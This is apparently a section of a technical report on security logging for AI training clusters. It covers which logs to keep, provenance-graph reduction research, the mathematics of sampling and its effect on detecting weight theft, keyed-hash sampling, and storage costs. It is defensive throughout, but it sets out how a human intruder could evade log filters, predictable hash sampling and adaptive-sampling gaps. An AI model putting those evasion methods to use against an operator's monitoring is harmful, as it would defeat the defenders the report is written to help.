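The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM/SOAR ingestion* (2025), which CISA and other agencies helped to write, ranks 14 categories of logs. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software comes first, followed by network devices, Microsoft domain controllers, Active Directory (Microsoft's directory of accounts) and Windows computers. Containers, the isolated packages in which many training jobs run, are ninth, mobile phone management is 11th and Linux auditing is 13th.

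This order, which the guide describes as a starting point for a typical enterprise network, suits an office better than a training cluster. GPU servers generally run Linux, so a company that followed the order strictly would connect its employees' phones before its training servers. The top category also fits poorly, because many of the EDR records on the list, such as registry changes, exist only on Windows. The guide has no entries for job schedulers or for the large shared file systems that hold checkpoints.

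Another, less obvious problem is that the guide often lists only failures. Its lists for Linux and for EDR software include unsuccessful attempts to open files without permission, but not successful reads. It marks file downloads from Amazon's S3 storage service "Errors Only". An intruder who downloaded files with a stolen key would cause no errors, because S3 would treat the requests as legitimate. An operator who followed only the line about S3 downloads would therefore not record the theft. The guide is inconsistent, since it also lists all of Amazon's server access logs, which include successful downloads, and all reads from Microsoft's cloud storage.

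The advice on networks applies to training clusters much better. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for flow records from critical servers, administrators' networks and development networks, and for a record of every configuration change to a firewall or router. It also tells operators to assess each source's purpose, priority, volume and analytical value for themselves. A cluster operator would do better to make that assessment than to follow the ranking.

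### Five ways to shrink a log

Sorting the logs reduces the SIEM bill but leaves 44 TB a day for cheap storage. An operator can reduce that volume further, at some risk to later investigations.

Removing exact duplicates carries the least risk. If two collectors on one server send the same login record, deleting one copy loses no information about the login. But separate events can also produce identical lines. If a server's timestamps are precise only to the second, ten failed logins in one second may look like one failed login reported ten times, and removing the duplicates would hide the number of attempts. A serial number on each record prevents this.

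Storing message templates is also safe if the software keeps every value that changes. Most log lines consist of fixed text and a few such values. For a line such as "accepted key K for account A from address X", the software can store the fixed words once, then keep a template number and three values for each login, and investigators can rebuild the original line exactly. This should work especially well in a training cluster, where thousands of nearly identical servers start the same programs. But if the software keeps only the template and a count, investigators can't tell which account logged in or from where.

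Removing fields to cut process records from 1,500 bytes to 500 would save 54 TB a day in the high case, but investigators would lose the details in those fields. Without the full command, for example, they could see that someone ran a copying program but not what it copied or where the copy went. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends extracting only the fields that analysts need, which is good advice for the SIEM as long as the full records are kept in cheap storage.

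Merging repeats into counts loses the time and order of events. In the earlier example of the stolen key, investigators identified the intruder's login because it took place at 10:40, when the engineer was on a plane. A count of 14 logins on 3 February would have hidden it. A count also can't show whether a process read a checkpoint before or after it opened a connection to the internet. Under an older US military rule, listed in STIG-A-View's *The operating system must not alter original content or time ordering*, records are no longer usable for forensic analysis if a reduction tool changes their content or order. By that standard, merged records can supplement the originals but not replace them.

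Dropping a whole log source is the most dangerous method, because it loses all the evidence that source would have provided. The Australian Signals Directorate says an organisation may decide, after assessing the risk, to collect logs from only a percentage of its desktop computers to represent the rest. That might be enough to learn what normal activity looks like, but it would not help to investigate an intruder on one of the computers left out.

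One of the agency's methods for reducing volume is to leave unwanted logs on the machine that wrote them, where analysts can fetch them later. This is a poor choice for GPU servers because they may have no disk, and an intruder with root access could delete the logs.

### Merging records without losing cause and effect

Researchers have looked for ways to merge records while preserving the order that investigators need. Inam, Chen and colleagues explain in *SoK* that software can turn a machine's log into a dependency graph, a map of which events could have influenced which others. Investigators start from a suspicious event and trace the links backwards to the point of entry, then forwards to everything the intruder may have affected.

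The simplest method merges identical records only when they are next to each other. In an example from Hossain (2018), the software can merge two reads of the same file by program A, but not if program B writes to another file between them. On a busy server, an unrelated event almost always occurs between two reads.

*High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) leaves out events that don't affect an investigator's trace of causes and effects. Its strict method can merge two reads of a file by the same process if, between them, nothing wrote to the file and the process didn't write or send anything. Either read then leads the investigator to the same causes and effects.

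The test used a month of records from 31 computers in a corporate research laboratory, more than 10 billion events in all. The strict method removed 56% of the data on average. A looser rule for programs that access many files in a short burst raised this to 70%, and removing records of temporary files and certain special system files raised it to 77%.

Xu and colleagues then picked 20,000 events at random and traced each one backwards. The strict method added no false links to the traces, and the looser rule added some in 45 cases, or 0.2%. For comparison, they merged all similar events within ten seconds, whatever their causes. This added false links in 2,778 cases, or 13.9%, and saved less space than the strict method.

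On Linux, the three steps together removed 90% of the records from background system programs but only about a third of those from communication programs. The communication programs include SSH, the usual tool for logging in to Linux servers remotely, and an intruder would probably use it too.

In *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018) achieved larger reductions by considering the whole graph. If two routes lead from the same source to the same file, their software can sometimes drop a link from one, because a trace will still find the source by the other. They used logs from their laboratory's servers and from a simulated attack for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

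| Method, on the data used by Hossain and colleagues | Average reduction in events | What a trace still finds |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' strict method | 1.8 times | The same causes and effects from any event |
| Full dependence preservation | 7 times | The same causes and effects from any event |
| Source dependence preservation | 9.2 times | The entry point, and everything affected from there |

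All three methods lose exact times, because a merged record covers a range from the first event to the last. If a process read a checkpoint at 02:00 and again at 05:00, a single record might cover all three hours.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2018) use templates for the same purpose in *Node-Merge*. In their abstract, available in the research archive CPS-VO, they claim a reduction of up to 75.7 times, with accuracy "nearly completely" preserved. That is a best case and depends on the workload, so an operator shouldn't count on it when budgeting.

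#### How much evidence survives

*On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) independently tested several of these methods in six attack scenarios. It counted how many of the relevant records survived, whereas earlier researchers had usually shown that an investigator could still solve a few attacks the researchers had picked. Some methods shrank logs by as much as 93.7% but kept as little as 7.3% of the evidence left by the attacker.

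This is compatible with Hossain and colleagues' proof that their method preserves the results of a trace, because the two papers measure different things. A trace can still lead from the stolen checkpoint to the intruder's login after the software has deleted most of the records along the way. That may be enough to find the entry point, but the deleted records matter for working out how many times the intruder read a checkpoint, or when.

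Michael and colleagues also tested garbage collection, which deletes records of things that no longer exist and didn't affect anything that still exists. It works well for temporary files. But a network connection also stops existing when it closes, so the method may delete records of data leaving the cluster. Those are probably the worst records to lose for a company worried about stolen weights.

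Their own alternative, LogApprox, learns which files each program normally uses and deletes routine reads and writes of those files. It keeps all records that link processes to each other or to the network. In their tests, it kept every record that identified the attack and reduced the logs about as much as the other methods did. But training programs normally read checkpoints, so if an intruder stole one by running the usual training program, the reads might match the learned pattern and be deleted. The operator should therefore exempt checkpoints from any such filter.

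#### What this would save on the reference cluster

The sevenfold reduction wouldn't apply to most of the reference cluster's 43 TB. Hossain and colleagues merge only reads, writes and the loading of program files, which typically make up more than 95% of events in their kind of log. They keep every record of a new process, and those records account for 27 TB of the cluster's total. Flow records wouldn't shrink much either, since each one already summarises a whole connection. If only the 5.2 TB of storage records shrank by a factor of seven, the total would fall by 10%, to about 39 TB.

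Even that may be too optimistic for some jobs, because merging depends on the same process using the same file repeatedly. A training job that opens thousands of small files may read each one only once.

The research is more useful for logs that the operator doesn't yet collect. The estimate for the reference cluster doesn't include a log of every read and write on the GPU servers' own disks and memory-based file systems. Xu and colleagues found that a server could produce 10 to 100 million such events a day. At an assumed 200 bytes each, that would be 25 to 250 TB a day across 12,500 servers. A sevenfold reduction would bring the lower figure to less than 4 TB, which an operator might be able to afford. Processing power shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because Hossain and colleagues handled nearly a million events a second on one core of a laptop.

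### When a filter gives an intruder somewhere to hide

Suppose each GPU server starts 50 processes a second, and automatic health checks account for 20 of them. The health-check records take up 10.8 TB a day, a quarter of all security logs in the high case, and no analyst has ever found anything interesting in them. An engineer writes a filter that discards every process record from the health-check account. Each server has a copy of the filter in its collector's settings.

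An intruder with a stolen key and root access to one server could read the filter's settings and run a program under the health-check account, so that the filter discards the record of the program running. If the program copies a checkpoint from storage, the storage log still shows the read, and an alert rule could catch it because health checks have no reason to open checkpoints. But if the program copies the weights from the server's own memory, the storage log shows nothing unusual. Network flow records may show that data left the server, but investigators won't know which program sent it or whether the intruder ran the same program on other servers.

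The engineer could write a narrower filter that discards a record only if the account, the parent process, the full command and a hash of the program file all match an approved health check. The intruder's program would then stay in the log. The collector could also keep an hourly count of the records it discards on each server, to make sudden changes visible. Someone would have to update the approved list whenever the health checks changed. If they forgot, the operator would pay to store up to 10.8 TB of useless records a day until someone noticed, but that is much better than losing useful ones.

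Before approving any filter, the security team should ask whether an intruder could make malicious activity match it. An intruder with root access can easily run a program under another account's name, and so could evade a filter that discards logs by account name. Disguising a login as a GPU temperature reading is much harder, so the operator can discard those readings with little worry.

Devices that nobody has connected to the logging system are just as useful to an intruder, as network appliances were in the BRICKSTORM campaign. A training cluster has many devices that could be missed, including switches, storage controllers and the small management computer inside each server that lets administrators restart it remotely. These devices probably produce few security records, so log volume is a weak reason to leave them out.

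The main argument against keeping more logs is that they overwhelm analysts with false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate advises adding a new source to a SIEM only after checking that the existing ones are useful, and warns that too much data can also slow the platform. Large logs slow investigations too. Michael and colleagues cite earlier research in which even a simple backward trace could take days.

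This is a good reason to keep the SIEM small, but a weaker reason to discard records. Records in cheap storage don't raise false alarms, and investigators can narrow a search to particular servers and dates before restoring anything. Fei, Li and colleagues (2021) note that tracing can uncover breaches only if the company has stored comprehensive records over a long period. When the operator is unsure about a source, keeping its records in cheap storage is usually better than discarding them.

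Cost can still justify discarding a very large log source that provides little evidence of intruders. For example, traces of data exchanges between GPUs would increase the volume sent to cheap storage by about two thirds, or 30 TB a day, and an intruder could avoid appearing in them by using other software.

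## What sampling does to detection

An operator that can't afford to keep a log source in full can keep a sample. A 1% sample costs about a hundredth as much to store and still gives good estimates of totals, such as how many bytes left the cluster yesterday. But it leaves out 99% of the records, and the evidence of an intrusion may consist of only a few.

### Six ways to draw a sample

In uniform random sampling, software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each record and keeps the record if the number is below the sampling rate, *p*. With *p* at 0.01, it keeps about one record in 100. Each decision is independent of the others and of the record's content, so estimates from the sample are unbiased.

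Taking one record in every *N* needs only a counter, which is convenient on busy network equipment. But Zseby, Molina and colleagues (2009) warn in the internet standard *Sampling and Filtering Techniques for IP Packet Selection* that the sample can be biased if the data repeats at an interval similar to the counter's. This happened at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites. Its estimate of the bytes served by one website was consistently too high, according to its *Over 700 million events/second* (2025), because one program took events at equal intervals, starting with the first in each batch. The first was often a large web page and the rest were small files such as icons, so large responses were overrepresented. Shuffling the events before sampling solved the problem.

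Many activities in a training cluster repeat in a regular pattern. If a health check always writes the same ten records in the same order, and the server writes little else, sampling every tenth record will keep the same record from each check and drop the other nine.

In hash-based sampling, the software hashes a field such as the account, session or job number, and keeps the record if the result falls within a chosen range. The same job number always gives the same hash, so thousands of servers can decide separately and still keep or drop all of a job's records. Zseby and colleagues classify this as filtering because it involves no chance, but engineers often use it to imitate random sampling.

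In stratified sampling, the software sorts records into groups and samples each group at its own rate. For example, an operator could keep every process record from people's accounts and 1% of those from automatic health checks. As with a filter, the grouping has to depend on something an intruder can't easily fake.

Adaptive sampling lowers the rate as the load rises, to keep the volume within a limit. CNCF reports that OpenAI's log collectors also sample according to a configuration that changes. This weakens security because the rate is lowest when the cluster is busiest. A restart of the reference cluster could produce 2.5 million process records in a minute. If the sampler can pass on only 60,000 a minute, it will keep 2.4% of them, and the same share of any commands an intruder runs during that minute. Failures occur about every half hour, so an intruder could wait for the next restart.

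The last method waits for a whole trace, meaning all the records that share a session or job number, before deciding what to keep. The software holds the records in memory until the session or job ends, then keeps them all if anything looks wrong. It also keeps a small random share of the other traces. This works well for website requests, which usually finish within seconds, but a training job can run for weeks. In the reference cluster's high case, servers write about 500 MB of security logs a second, so holding ten minutes of logs takes 300 GB of memory and holding eight hours takes 14 TB. The method also can't recognise an intrusion that looks normal at the time, such as the login with a stolen key on 3 February in the earlier example.

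### The chance of keeping one record, or all of them

Suppose an intruder leaves *k* records, any one of which would reveal the intrusion. Random sampling drops each record with probability 1 − *p*, so it drops all of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If an operator keeps a random 1% of log records, the chance of keeping at least one of an intruder's records is 4.9% if the intruder leaves five and 95% if the intruder leaves 300. In general, if the operator keeps a fraction *p* of records, an intruder has to leave about 3/*p* records before the operator has a 95% chance of keeping one. A 1% sample can therefore reveal someone who guesses thousands of passwords, but will usually miss someone who logs in five times with a stolen key.

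Reconstruction is much harder because investigators need every step. If an intrusion has *m* steps and each leaves one record, the chance of keeping them all is

*p*<sup>*m*</sup>.

A 10% sample keeps all four steps of a four-step intrusion once in 10,000 cases. To have a 95% chance of keeping all four, the operator would have to keep 98.7% of the records, so sampling would save almost nothing.

Some steps in an attack leave many more records than others. In the stolen-key example, the intruder's first login and the creation of the new service account left one record each. Suppose copying the checkpoint left 500 records of file reads. A 10% random sample would contain about 50 of them, more than enough to raise an alert that a service account had opened a checkpoint. But the sample would have only a 1% chance of including both the login record and the account-creation record. The company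 would learn about the theft promptly but probably never find out how the intruder got in.

Hashing by account improves the odds of reconstruction but reduces the odds of an alert.

| What has to survive | Random sampling | Hash of the account |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 5 records from one account, 1% sample | 4.9% | 1% |
| At least one of 300 records from one account, 1% sample | 95% | 1% |
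| All four steps by one account, 10% sample | 0.01% | 10% |
| All four steps, split between two accounts, 10% sample | 0.01% | 1% |

The stolen-key intrusion belongs in the last row because the intruder used the engineer's account and then a service account. Hashing makes sampling 100 times more likely to keep the full record of the intrusion, but at least part of it would still be lost in 99 cases out of 100.

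Random sampling can also cause false alarms when an alert rule compares two records. One rule mentioned earlier flags accounts that reach a storage server without passing through the bastion host. If the operator keeps a random 10% of all logins, nine in ten of the surviving storage logins will have lost their matching bastion record, and the rule will flag them all. Sampling by a hash of the account avoids this because it keeps or drops all of an account's logins together.

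The operator can protect most alerts by running detection rules on the full stream and sampling only what goes into storage. This takes processing power but no extra storage. It doesn't help threat hunting, which relies on stored records.

### A terabyte of stolen weights

The theft of a large model is one of the cases where sampling works best. A network switch may carry too much traffic to record every packet. Stealing a one-terabyte model takes about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes each. If the switch samples one packet in 10,000 at random, the sample will still include about 67,000 packets from the theft.

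To estimate how much data left, the operator divides the size of each sampled packet by its chance of selection and adds up the results. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the size of a sampled packet and *p<sub>i</sub>* its chance of selection, the estimated total and its variance are

*T* = Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*,

*V* = Σ *x<sub>i</sub>*² (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) / *p<sub>i</sub>*².

Cloudflare uses these formulas, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for its traffic statistics. This variance formula is valid only if the software selects each packet independently, which is another reason to avoid taking every *N*th packet. When all packets are the same size and *p* is small, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*n* of the total, where *n* is the number of packets in the sample.

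| Transfer | Packets | Expected in a 1-in-10,000 sample | Chance of seeing at least one | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control connection | 200 | 0.02 | 2% | No useful estimate |
| 100 MB | 67,000 | 7 | 99.9% | About 76% |
| 10 GB | 6.7 million | 670 | Nearly 100% | 7.6% |
| 1 TB | 670 million | 67,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.8% |

For the stolen terabyte, the margin of error is less than 8 GB. If an intruder sent 10 GB a day for 100 days, the sampled records would still give a fairly accurate total for each day. Splitting the data among many destinations wouldn't hide it either if the operator added up everything that each server sent. Ordinary traffic is the bigger difficulty. If the link out of the cluster normally carries 20 TB a day, give or take 2 TB, an extra terabyte may not stand out even in complete records.

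An intruder uses the control connection in the table to send commands to a backdoor. A sample has a 2% chance of including at least one of its 200 packets. If the intruder made one such connection every day for 242 days, that chance would rise to 99%, but on average about 50 days would pass before the first packet appeared in the sample. Investigators who dated the break-in from that packet would place it too late, just as they might if the early logs had expired.

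Complete flow records are far better for detection than sampled traffic. The operator should summarise traffic in flow records before considering sampling, at least at the cluster's border, where full flow records were assumed to take up only 0.2 TB a day.

### Experiments on sampled traffic

*Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) tested four sampling methods on traffic recorded from a large internet provider's main network. The first test looked for sudden surges in the number of new flows (connections) in 17 hours of traffic. The detector compared the variation within each minute with the variation over the whole recording, and found 21 surges in the unsampled data.

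Two of the methods sampled packets or flows at random. Smart sampling keeps every flow above a chosen size and keeps smaller ones with a probability proportional to their size. Sample-and-hold selects packets at random and, after selecting one, counts every later packet in the same flow. The test compared the methods at settings that kept roughly the same number of flows.

| Packet sampling rate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
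|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flows in the sample | 36.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Surges found: random packets | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Surges found: random flows | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Surges found: smart sampling | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Surges found: sample-and-hold | 18 | 2 | 1 |

Random flow sampling did best because most of the surges consisted of small flows, which the other methods tend to miss. It still missed eight surges at the lowest sampling rate because random selection adds noise. Mai and colleagues estimate that this noise made up almost 80% of the variation at that rate and hid the smaller surges. None of the methods produced a false alarm in this test.

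The 21 surges weren't necessarily attacks. Mai and colleagues didn't investigate their causes, and they set the detector's threshold to catch every obvious spike in the full data. The test therefore measures how well sampling preserves the detector's full-data results. It used a single recording made in 2003.

The methods would rank quite differently for detecting the theft of model weights. At the middle setting, smart sampling found only one surge, but it kept every flow of at least 75 packets, so it would have kept a terabyte transfer. Random flow sampling would have missed the transfer 92% of the time if the thief used a single connection. Smart sampling might also keep a 200-packet control connection, although the software in this test ended flows after a one-minute timeout, which could split a slow connection into several small flows.

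A second test looked for port scans, in which someone tries many addresses or ports to find a way in. One detector treated a connection as failed if it contained only the opening packet, and flagged sources with many failures. It found 79.6% of the known scanners in the complete data, about 81% when one packet in ten was sampled, and 45.6% when one in 500 was.

Sampling one packet in ten at random slightly improved detection, but the improvement was misleading because false alarms tripled. When sampling left only the opening packet of a successful connection, the detector counted the connection as failed. It therefore flagged some real scanners it had previously missed, but also many innocent machines. The flow-based methods caused very few false alarms because they kept or dropped whole flows. With random flow sampling, the detector's success rate fell by only 15% between the full data and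 the setting equivalent to one packet in 500.

A different port scan detector, based on how many addresses or ports each source tried, produced about a tenth as many false alarms under packet sampling. So the choice of detection rule can matter as much as the sampling rate.

In *Impact of packet sampling on anomaly detection metrics* (2006), Brauckhoff, Tellenbach and colleagues studied the same problem using traffic from the Blaster worm, which spread by scanning for vulnerable Windows computers. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Impact of Traffic Sampling on AATAC’s DDoS Detection*, packet sampling harmed flow-based detection more than entropy-based detection. Entropy measures how evenly traffic is spread, for instance over destination addresses. A scanning worm alters that spread so much that the change can still be visible in a sample.

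Programs that look for specific content in packets appear to do worse. *Characterizing and Improving Distributed Intrusion Detection Systems* compared results from Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, on complete and sampled data. Performance dropped considerably even when Snort received one packet in five. That is unsurprising, since a sample at that rate has only a 4% chance of including both packets of a pattern spread over two. Chuah and Mai helped with the paper, so it isn't entirely independent of their work.

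Newer product documentation is consistent with the experiments. Progress' *Limitations of Flowmon ADS with packet level sampling*, updated in May 2026, lists one method that predicts broad measures, such as data volume and the number of active machines, as resistant to packet sampling. It warns that with sampling, more sensitive methods may produce more false alarms and miss more real problems.

All of these tests concern network traffic, so they provide little evidence about sampled login or process records. The formulas are a better guide for those records, and they give poor odds of detecting a careful intruder.

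### What Cloudflare samples and what it keeps whole

Cloudflare's data pipeline took in up to 706 million events a second in December 2024. *Cloudflare uses ClickHouse for quadrillion-event analytics* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was running analytics across quadrillions of events a day. That would be at least 16 times the earlier rate, though the two figures may not count the same thing.

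Cloudflare stores its analytics data at three resolutions: 100%, 10% and 1%. A query that would read too many rows uses a coarser resolution. If the queue that feeds the database is overloaded, the pipeline can skip the full-resolution copy and still deliver a smaller one. This usually does little harm to a graph of traffic over time.

When a buffer fills, the software drops records from the largest data streams first and keeps everything from the small ones. Cloudflare also keeps a much smaller share of events from busy customers than from those with about ten events a day. A training cluster could similarly protect its login records by reserving part of the buffer for them.

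Each event in Cloudflare's sample includes the rate at which the software selected it. If a second program samples that data, the rates multiply, so two rates of one in 1,000 become one in a million. Analysts need the recorded rate to estimate totals after the sampling rate changes, and investigators need it to judge whether a missing record means that nothing happened.

Cloudflare keeps an even smaller share of packets. Its *Concepts* gives sampling rates between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for one of the company's attack-blocking services. For its network firewall, the rate can fall to one in a million. At that rate, the theft of a terabyte would still leave about 670 packets in the sample, enough to estimate the amount stolen to within 8%, but the 200-packet control connection would have a one in 5,000 chance of appearing.

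Cloudflare acknowledges that sampling may miss extremely rare events. When customers pay for the logs themselves, the buffers for each delivery job hold 100% of the logs the job covers. Cloudflare therefore samples the data used for charts, but not the records a customer might later need to investigate an incident. An AI company could reasonably make the same distinction.

### Which records to sample

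Sampling works for questions about how much or how often, but not for questions about who did something or which file they took. The following rules apply this to the reference cluster, and the rates in them are suggestions.

| Records | Rule |
|---|---|
| Logins, changes to accounts and permissions, changes to logging settings | Never sample |
| Checkpoint reads and job scheduler records | Never sample |
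| Flow records at the cluster's border | Never sample |
| Process records, except approved health checks | Never sample |
| Process records that exactly match an approved health check | Keep a random 1% |
| Reads of training data | Keep 10%, by a hash of the job number |
| Connections between GPU servers on the maintenance network | Never sample |
| Connections between GPU servers and storage | Keep a random 10% |
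| GPU temperatures and similar metrics | Sample as engineers prefer |

The two rules for connections inside the cluster differ because an intruder moving between GPU servers may leave only one flow record per move. Connections to storage are more repetitive, and the storage system separately records every checkpoint read.

In the high case, these rules would reduce the volume sent to cheap storage from 44 TB a day to about 20 TB, assuming that health checks produce 40% of process records and storage connections produce 90% of internal flow records. Nearly half of the saving comes from health checks. The narrow filter described earlier would save slightly more on those, but the 1% sample is worth keeping because it lets analysts check that the records are routine.

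Hash-based sampling needs a secret key. Suppose the software keeps an account's records when a public hash of its name ends in 0, which is true for one name in ten. An intruder who could create accounts would only have to try a name or two to find one whose records the software would drop. Keeping secret which hash values the software selects isn't enough because, as Zseby and colleagues point out, an attacker can use a public hash to construct any number of packets that the software will either all keep or all drop.

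With a keyed hash, the software mixes a secret value into the account name or job number before hashing it, so the intruder can't calculate the result. The hash function has to be cryptographically strong. For one simple type of hash, Zseby and colleagues say that an attacker who can see about 2/*p* decisions, or about 20 for a 10% sample, can construct more packets with the same outcome without knowing the key. They report that strong hash functions took 7 to 10 times as long as simpler ones. This is a serious problem for a router that has to hash every packet, but it hardly matters for logs, because the software can calculate the hash once per job and remember the result.

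The key shouldn't be on the GPU servers, where an intruder with root access could read it. The servers can send all their records to a central relay that holds the key and does the sampling. In the high case, each server sends about 40 kB a second on average, which is a small load for the maintenance network.

The operator should also change the key periodically, because an intruder who discovers that the software is dropping one account's records can keep using that account. But each new key changes which records are kept, so the relay may keep an account's records one month and drop them the next. When sampling by job number, the relay can avoid such gaps by using the old key for jobs already running and the new one for jobs that start later.

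## Long-term storage and a worked budget

In the high case, the reference cluster would still send about 20 TB of logs a day to cheap storage under the sampling rules above. Over 30 months, that adds up to about 18 PB before compression. Whether an operator can afford this depends mostly on the type of storage and the cost of writing logs to it.

### Why searchable storage costs more

A search system for logs also stores an index, which lists the records that contain each word or value. The index can take up as much space as the compressed records. Most operators also keep a second copy, or replica, of everything so that searches still work when a server fails. If 1 TB of logs compresses to 250 GB, the index adds another 250 GB and the operator keeps two copies, the total is back to 1 TB. All of it has to be on fast disks attached to servers that stay on, so that analysts and alert rules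 can search it at any time.

In *Understand New Sentinel Pricing Model with Sentinel Data Lake Tier*, Aboobakkar (2025) calculated the bill for keeping 10 GB of logs a day for two years, with the first six months in Microsoft Sentinel's searchable tier and the rest in its data lake. The total was $1,520.40 a month, including $1,290 for ingest. The remaining $230.40 exactly matches storage prices of $0.10 a month per searchable gigabyte after the first 90 days, which are free, and $0.026 a month per gigabyte in the lake.

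The example seems to overstate the cost of the lake. Microsoft bills lake storage as if every log compressed six to one, and Aboobakkar's total appears to leave out this discount. With it, a gigabyte of original logs costs less than half a cent a month in the lake, or about one twenty-third of the price of searchable storage.

Part of the saving in cheap storage comes from rearranging the data. An ordinary log file stores one record after another, while a column-oriented file stores all the times together, then all the accounts, then all the addresses. Neighbouring values are often nearly identical, so they compress well, and a search for one address can read the address column and skip the others. The file also stores the lowest and highest value in each block, so a search for 3 February can skip the blocks from other days. Like an index, these values reduce how much data a search has to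 read, and they take up almost no space.

Operators usually put these files in object storage, which keeps whole files on large, slow disks and retrieves them by name. The servers that search the files are separate, so the operator can rent them only during investigations. Many object stores split each file into pieces and add a few spare ones instead of keeping full copies. When a disk fails, they can rebuild the lost pieces from the remaining ones.

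Cloud companies also sell archive classes of object storage, which cost less per month, but a file may take hours to become readable. Customers also typically pay a retrieval fee and a minimum charge for several months of storage. Tape is slower still, because a drive has to load the cartridge and wind the tape to the right place. But a cartridge on a shelf uses no electricity, and an intruder can't erase it over the network.

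### Oak Ridge's four tiers

Oak Ridge uses a queue, databases, object storage and tape together. Shin and colleagues describe how long data stays in each.

| Tier | Technology | Raw data (about 1 TB a day) | Refined data (about 10 GB a day) | Final summaries (about 10 MB a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | Kafka, a queue | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Lake | Elasticsearch and Druid, two databases | 1 week | 1 month | 5 years |
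| Ocean | Column-oriented files in object storage | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Glacier | Tape | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

The volumes are probably order-of-magnitude estimates, since the paper elsewhere reports that the whole system takes in more than 4 TB a day. At 1 TB a day, the databases would hold 7 TB of raw data at any time and the object store about 1,800 TB before compression. The databases, which are the expensive tier, would hold less than half a percent of the raw data.

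The summaries stay in the databases much longer because they are small. Oak Ridge makes them by combining readings over intervals of, for example, 15 seconds and adding details such as which job was running. This works well for temperatures, but summarizing logins would lose details that investigators need. A security team should therefore keep its raw data the way Oak Ridge does and treat summaries only as a convenience.

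Oak Ridge designed the system mainly to run its machines rather than to detect intruders. Even so, five years of raw logs in object storage would preserve the record of entry in 99% of intrusions if the lengths of intruders' stays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 393 days. The laboratory can leave a large raw data set on tape if nobody has yet worked out how to refine it. This is also a sensible way to treat a new log source of unknown value.

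### Searchable, retrievable and immutable logs

According to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026), CISA published its *Logging Reference Architecture*, the technical guidance that Vought's memorandum called for, on 20 August 2026. Help Net Security reports that CISA treats the distinction between searchable, retrievable and immutable data as one of the most important storage decisions. Nobody, not even an administrator, can change or delete immutable data before a set date.

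Logs can be immutable in either searchable or retrievable storage, so an operator has to decide separately how quickly analysts need to search each source and whether its records might serve as evidence. In the reference cluster, records of checkpoint reads should be immediately searchable, with an immutable copy in the archive. Process records from GPU servers can go in retrievable storage, but they should also be immutable, since an intruder would have good reason to delete them.

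CISA's guidance calls keeping everything in the fastest storage tier "often unnecessary and unsustainable", according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The same passage warns that retention isn't enough if analysts can't search the right data in time.

The guidance also compares ways to connect a SIEM to long-term storage. Barmettler lists repository first, dual replication, selective feeds and SIEM first. With SIEM first, everything presumably goes into the SIEM before it goes anywhere else. CISA objects that this risks losing the original records and becomes expensive and brittle as volume grows.

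Suppose a software update changes the format of login records, and for three weeks the SIEM's parser drops each login's source address. An engineer can recover the addresses by correcting the parser and rerunning it on the original lines, but only if the operator kept an untouched copy of them outside the SIEM.

Sentinel copies everything in its searchable tier to the data lake at no extra charge, which is useful for keeping logs longer. But that copy has presumably been through the same parser, so an operator that wants the original lines has to send them to cheap storage separately and pay for that.

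### How far logs compress

The compression ratio affects the storage bill as much as the retention period does. ClickHouse measured a ratio of seventeen to one on its own logging platform, described earlier, but the company sells the database and its logs come from one kind of software. Microsoft's ratio of six to one is a billing rule that applies however well a customer's logs compress. The calculations below assume a ratio between the two, ten to one, for an operator's own files.

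Logs from a cluster's nearly identical servers should compress well. The main obstacle is random values. If each 500-byte process record contains three random 16-byte identifiers that never repeat, compression can't shrink it below 48 bytes, which limits the ratio to about ten to one. A hash of a program file is just as random, but it repeats every time the program runs, so the compressor can store it once and refer back to it.

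Operators can also lower the compression ratio by accident. Encrypted data looks random, so compressing records after encrypting them saves almost no space. Thousands of small files compress worse than a few large ones because each small file contains less repetition.

Filtering and sampling also lower the compression ratio, since they mostly remove repetitive records, which compress best. The health-check records in the reference cluster total 10.8 TB a day. If they compressed 50 to one, keeping all of them for 30 months at $0.02 per gigabyte per month would cost about $4,000 a month. Sampling them therefore saves very little on storage for an operator that keeps its own files. It saves much more in Microsoft's lake, where sending 10.8 TB a day costs about $49,000 a month before storage charges.

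### The cost formula

For logs that arrive at a steady rate, the monthly cost is

*C* = 30*Vp* + (*VR*/*c*)*s* + *Q*,

where *V* is the daily volume in gigabytes, *p* is the ingest price per gigabyte, *R* is the retention period in days, *c* is the compression ratio, *s* is the monthly storage price per gigabyte, and *Q* is the cost of queries and restores. If the logs pass through several tiers, each has its own storage term.

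A stream of 5 TB a day, compressed ten to one and kept for 30 months, takes up 5,000 × 912.5 / 10 = 456,250 GB, or about 456 TB. It would fit on 23 hard disks of 20 TB each, before any spare copies. A storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month is close to what Microsoft has charged. *Microsoft Sentinel Sizing and Pricing* gives $0.02 for long-term retention of an older class of Sentinel logs from April 2025, and storage in the Sentinel data lake costs $0.026. The table compares the cost of storing this stream with the cost of sending it to Sentinel.

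| 5 TB a day | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Sentinel ingest, pay-as-you-go at $4.30 per GB | $645,000 |
| Sentinel ingest, with a 5,000 GB commitment | $346,500 |
| Data lake ingest and processing, at $0.15 per GB | $22,500 |
| 30 months of storage in the data lake | $19,800 |
| 30 months of storage at 10:1 and $0.02 per GB | $9,100 |

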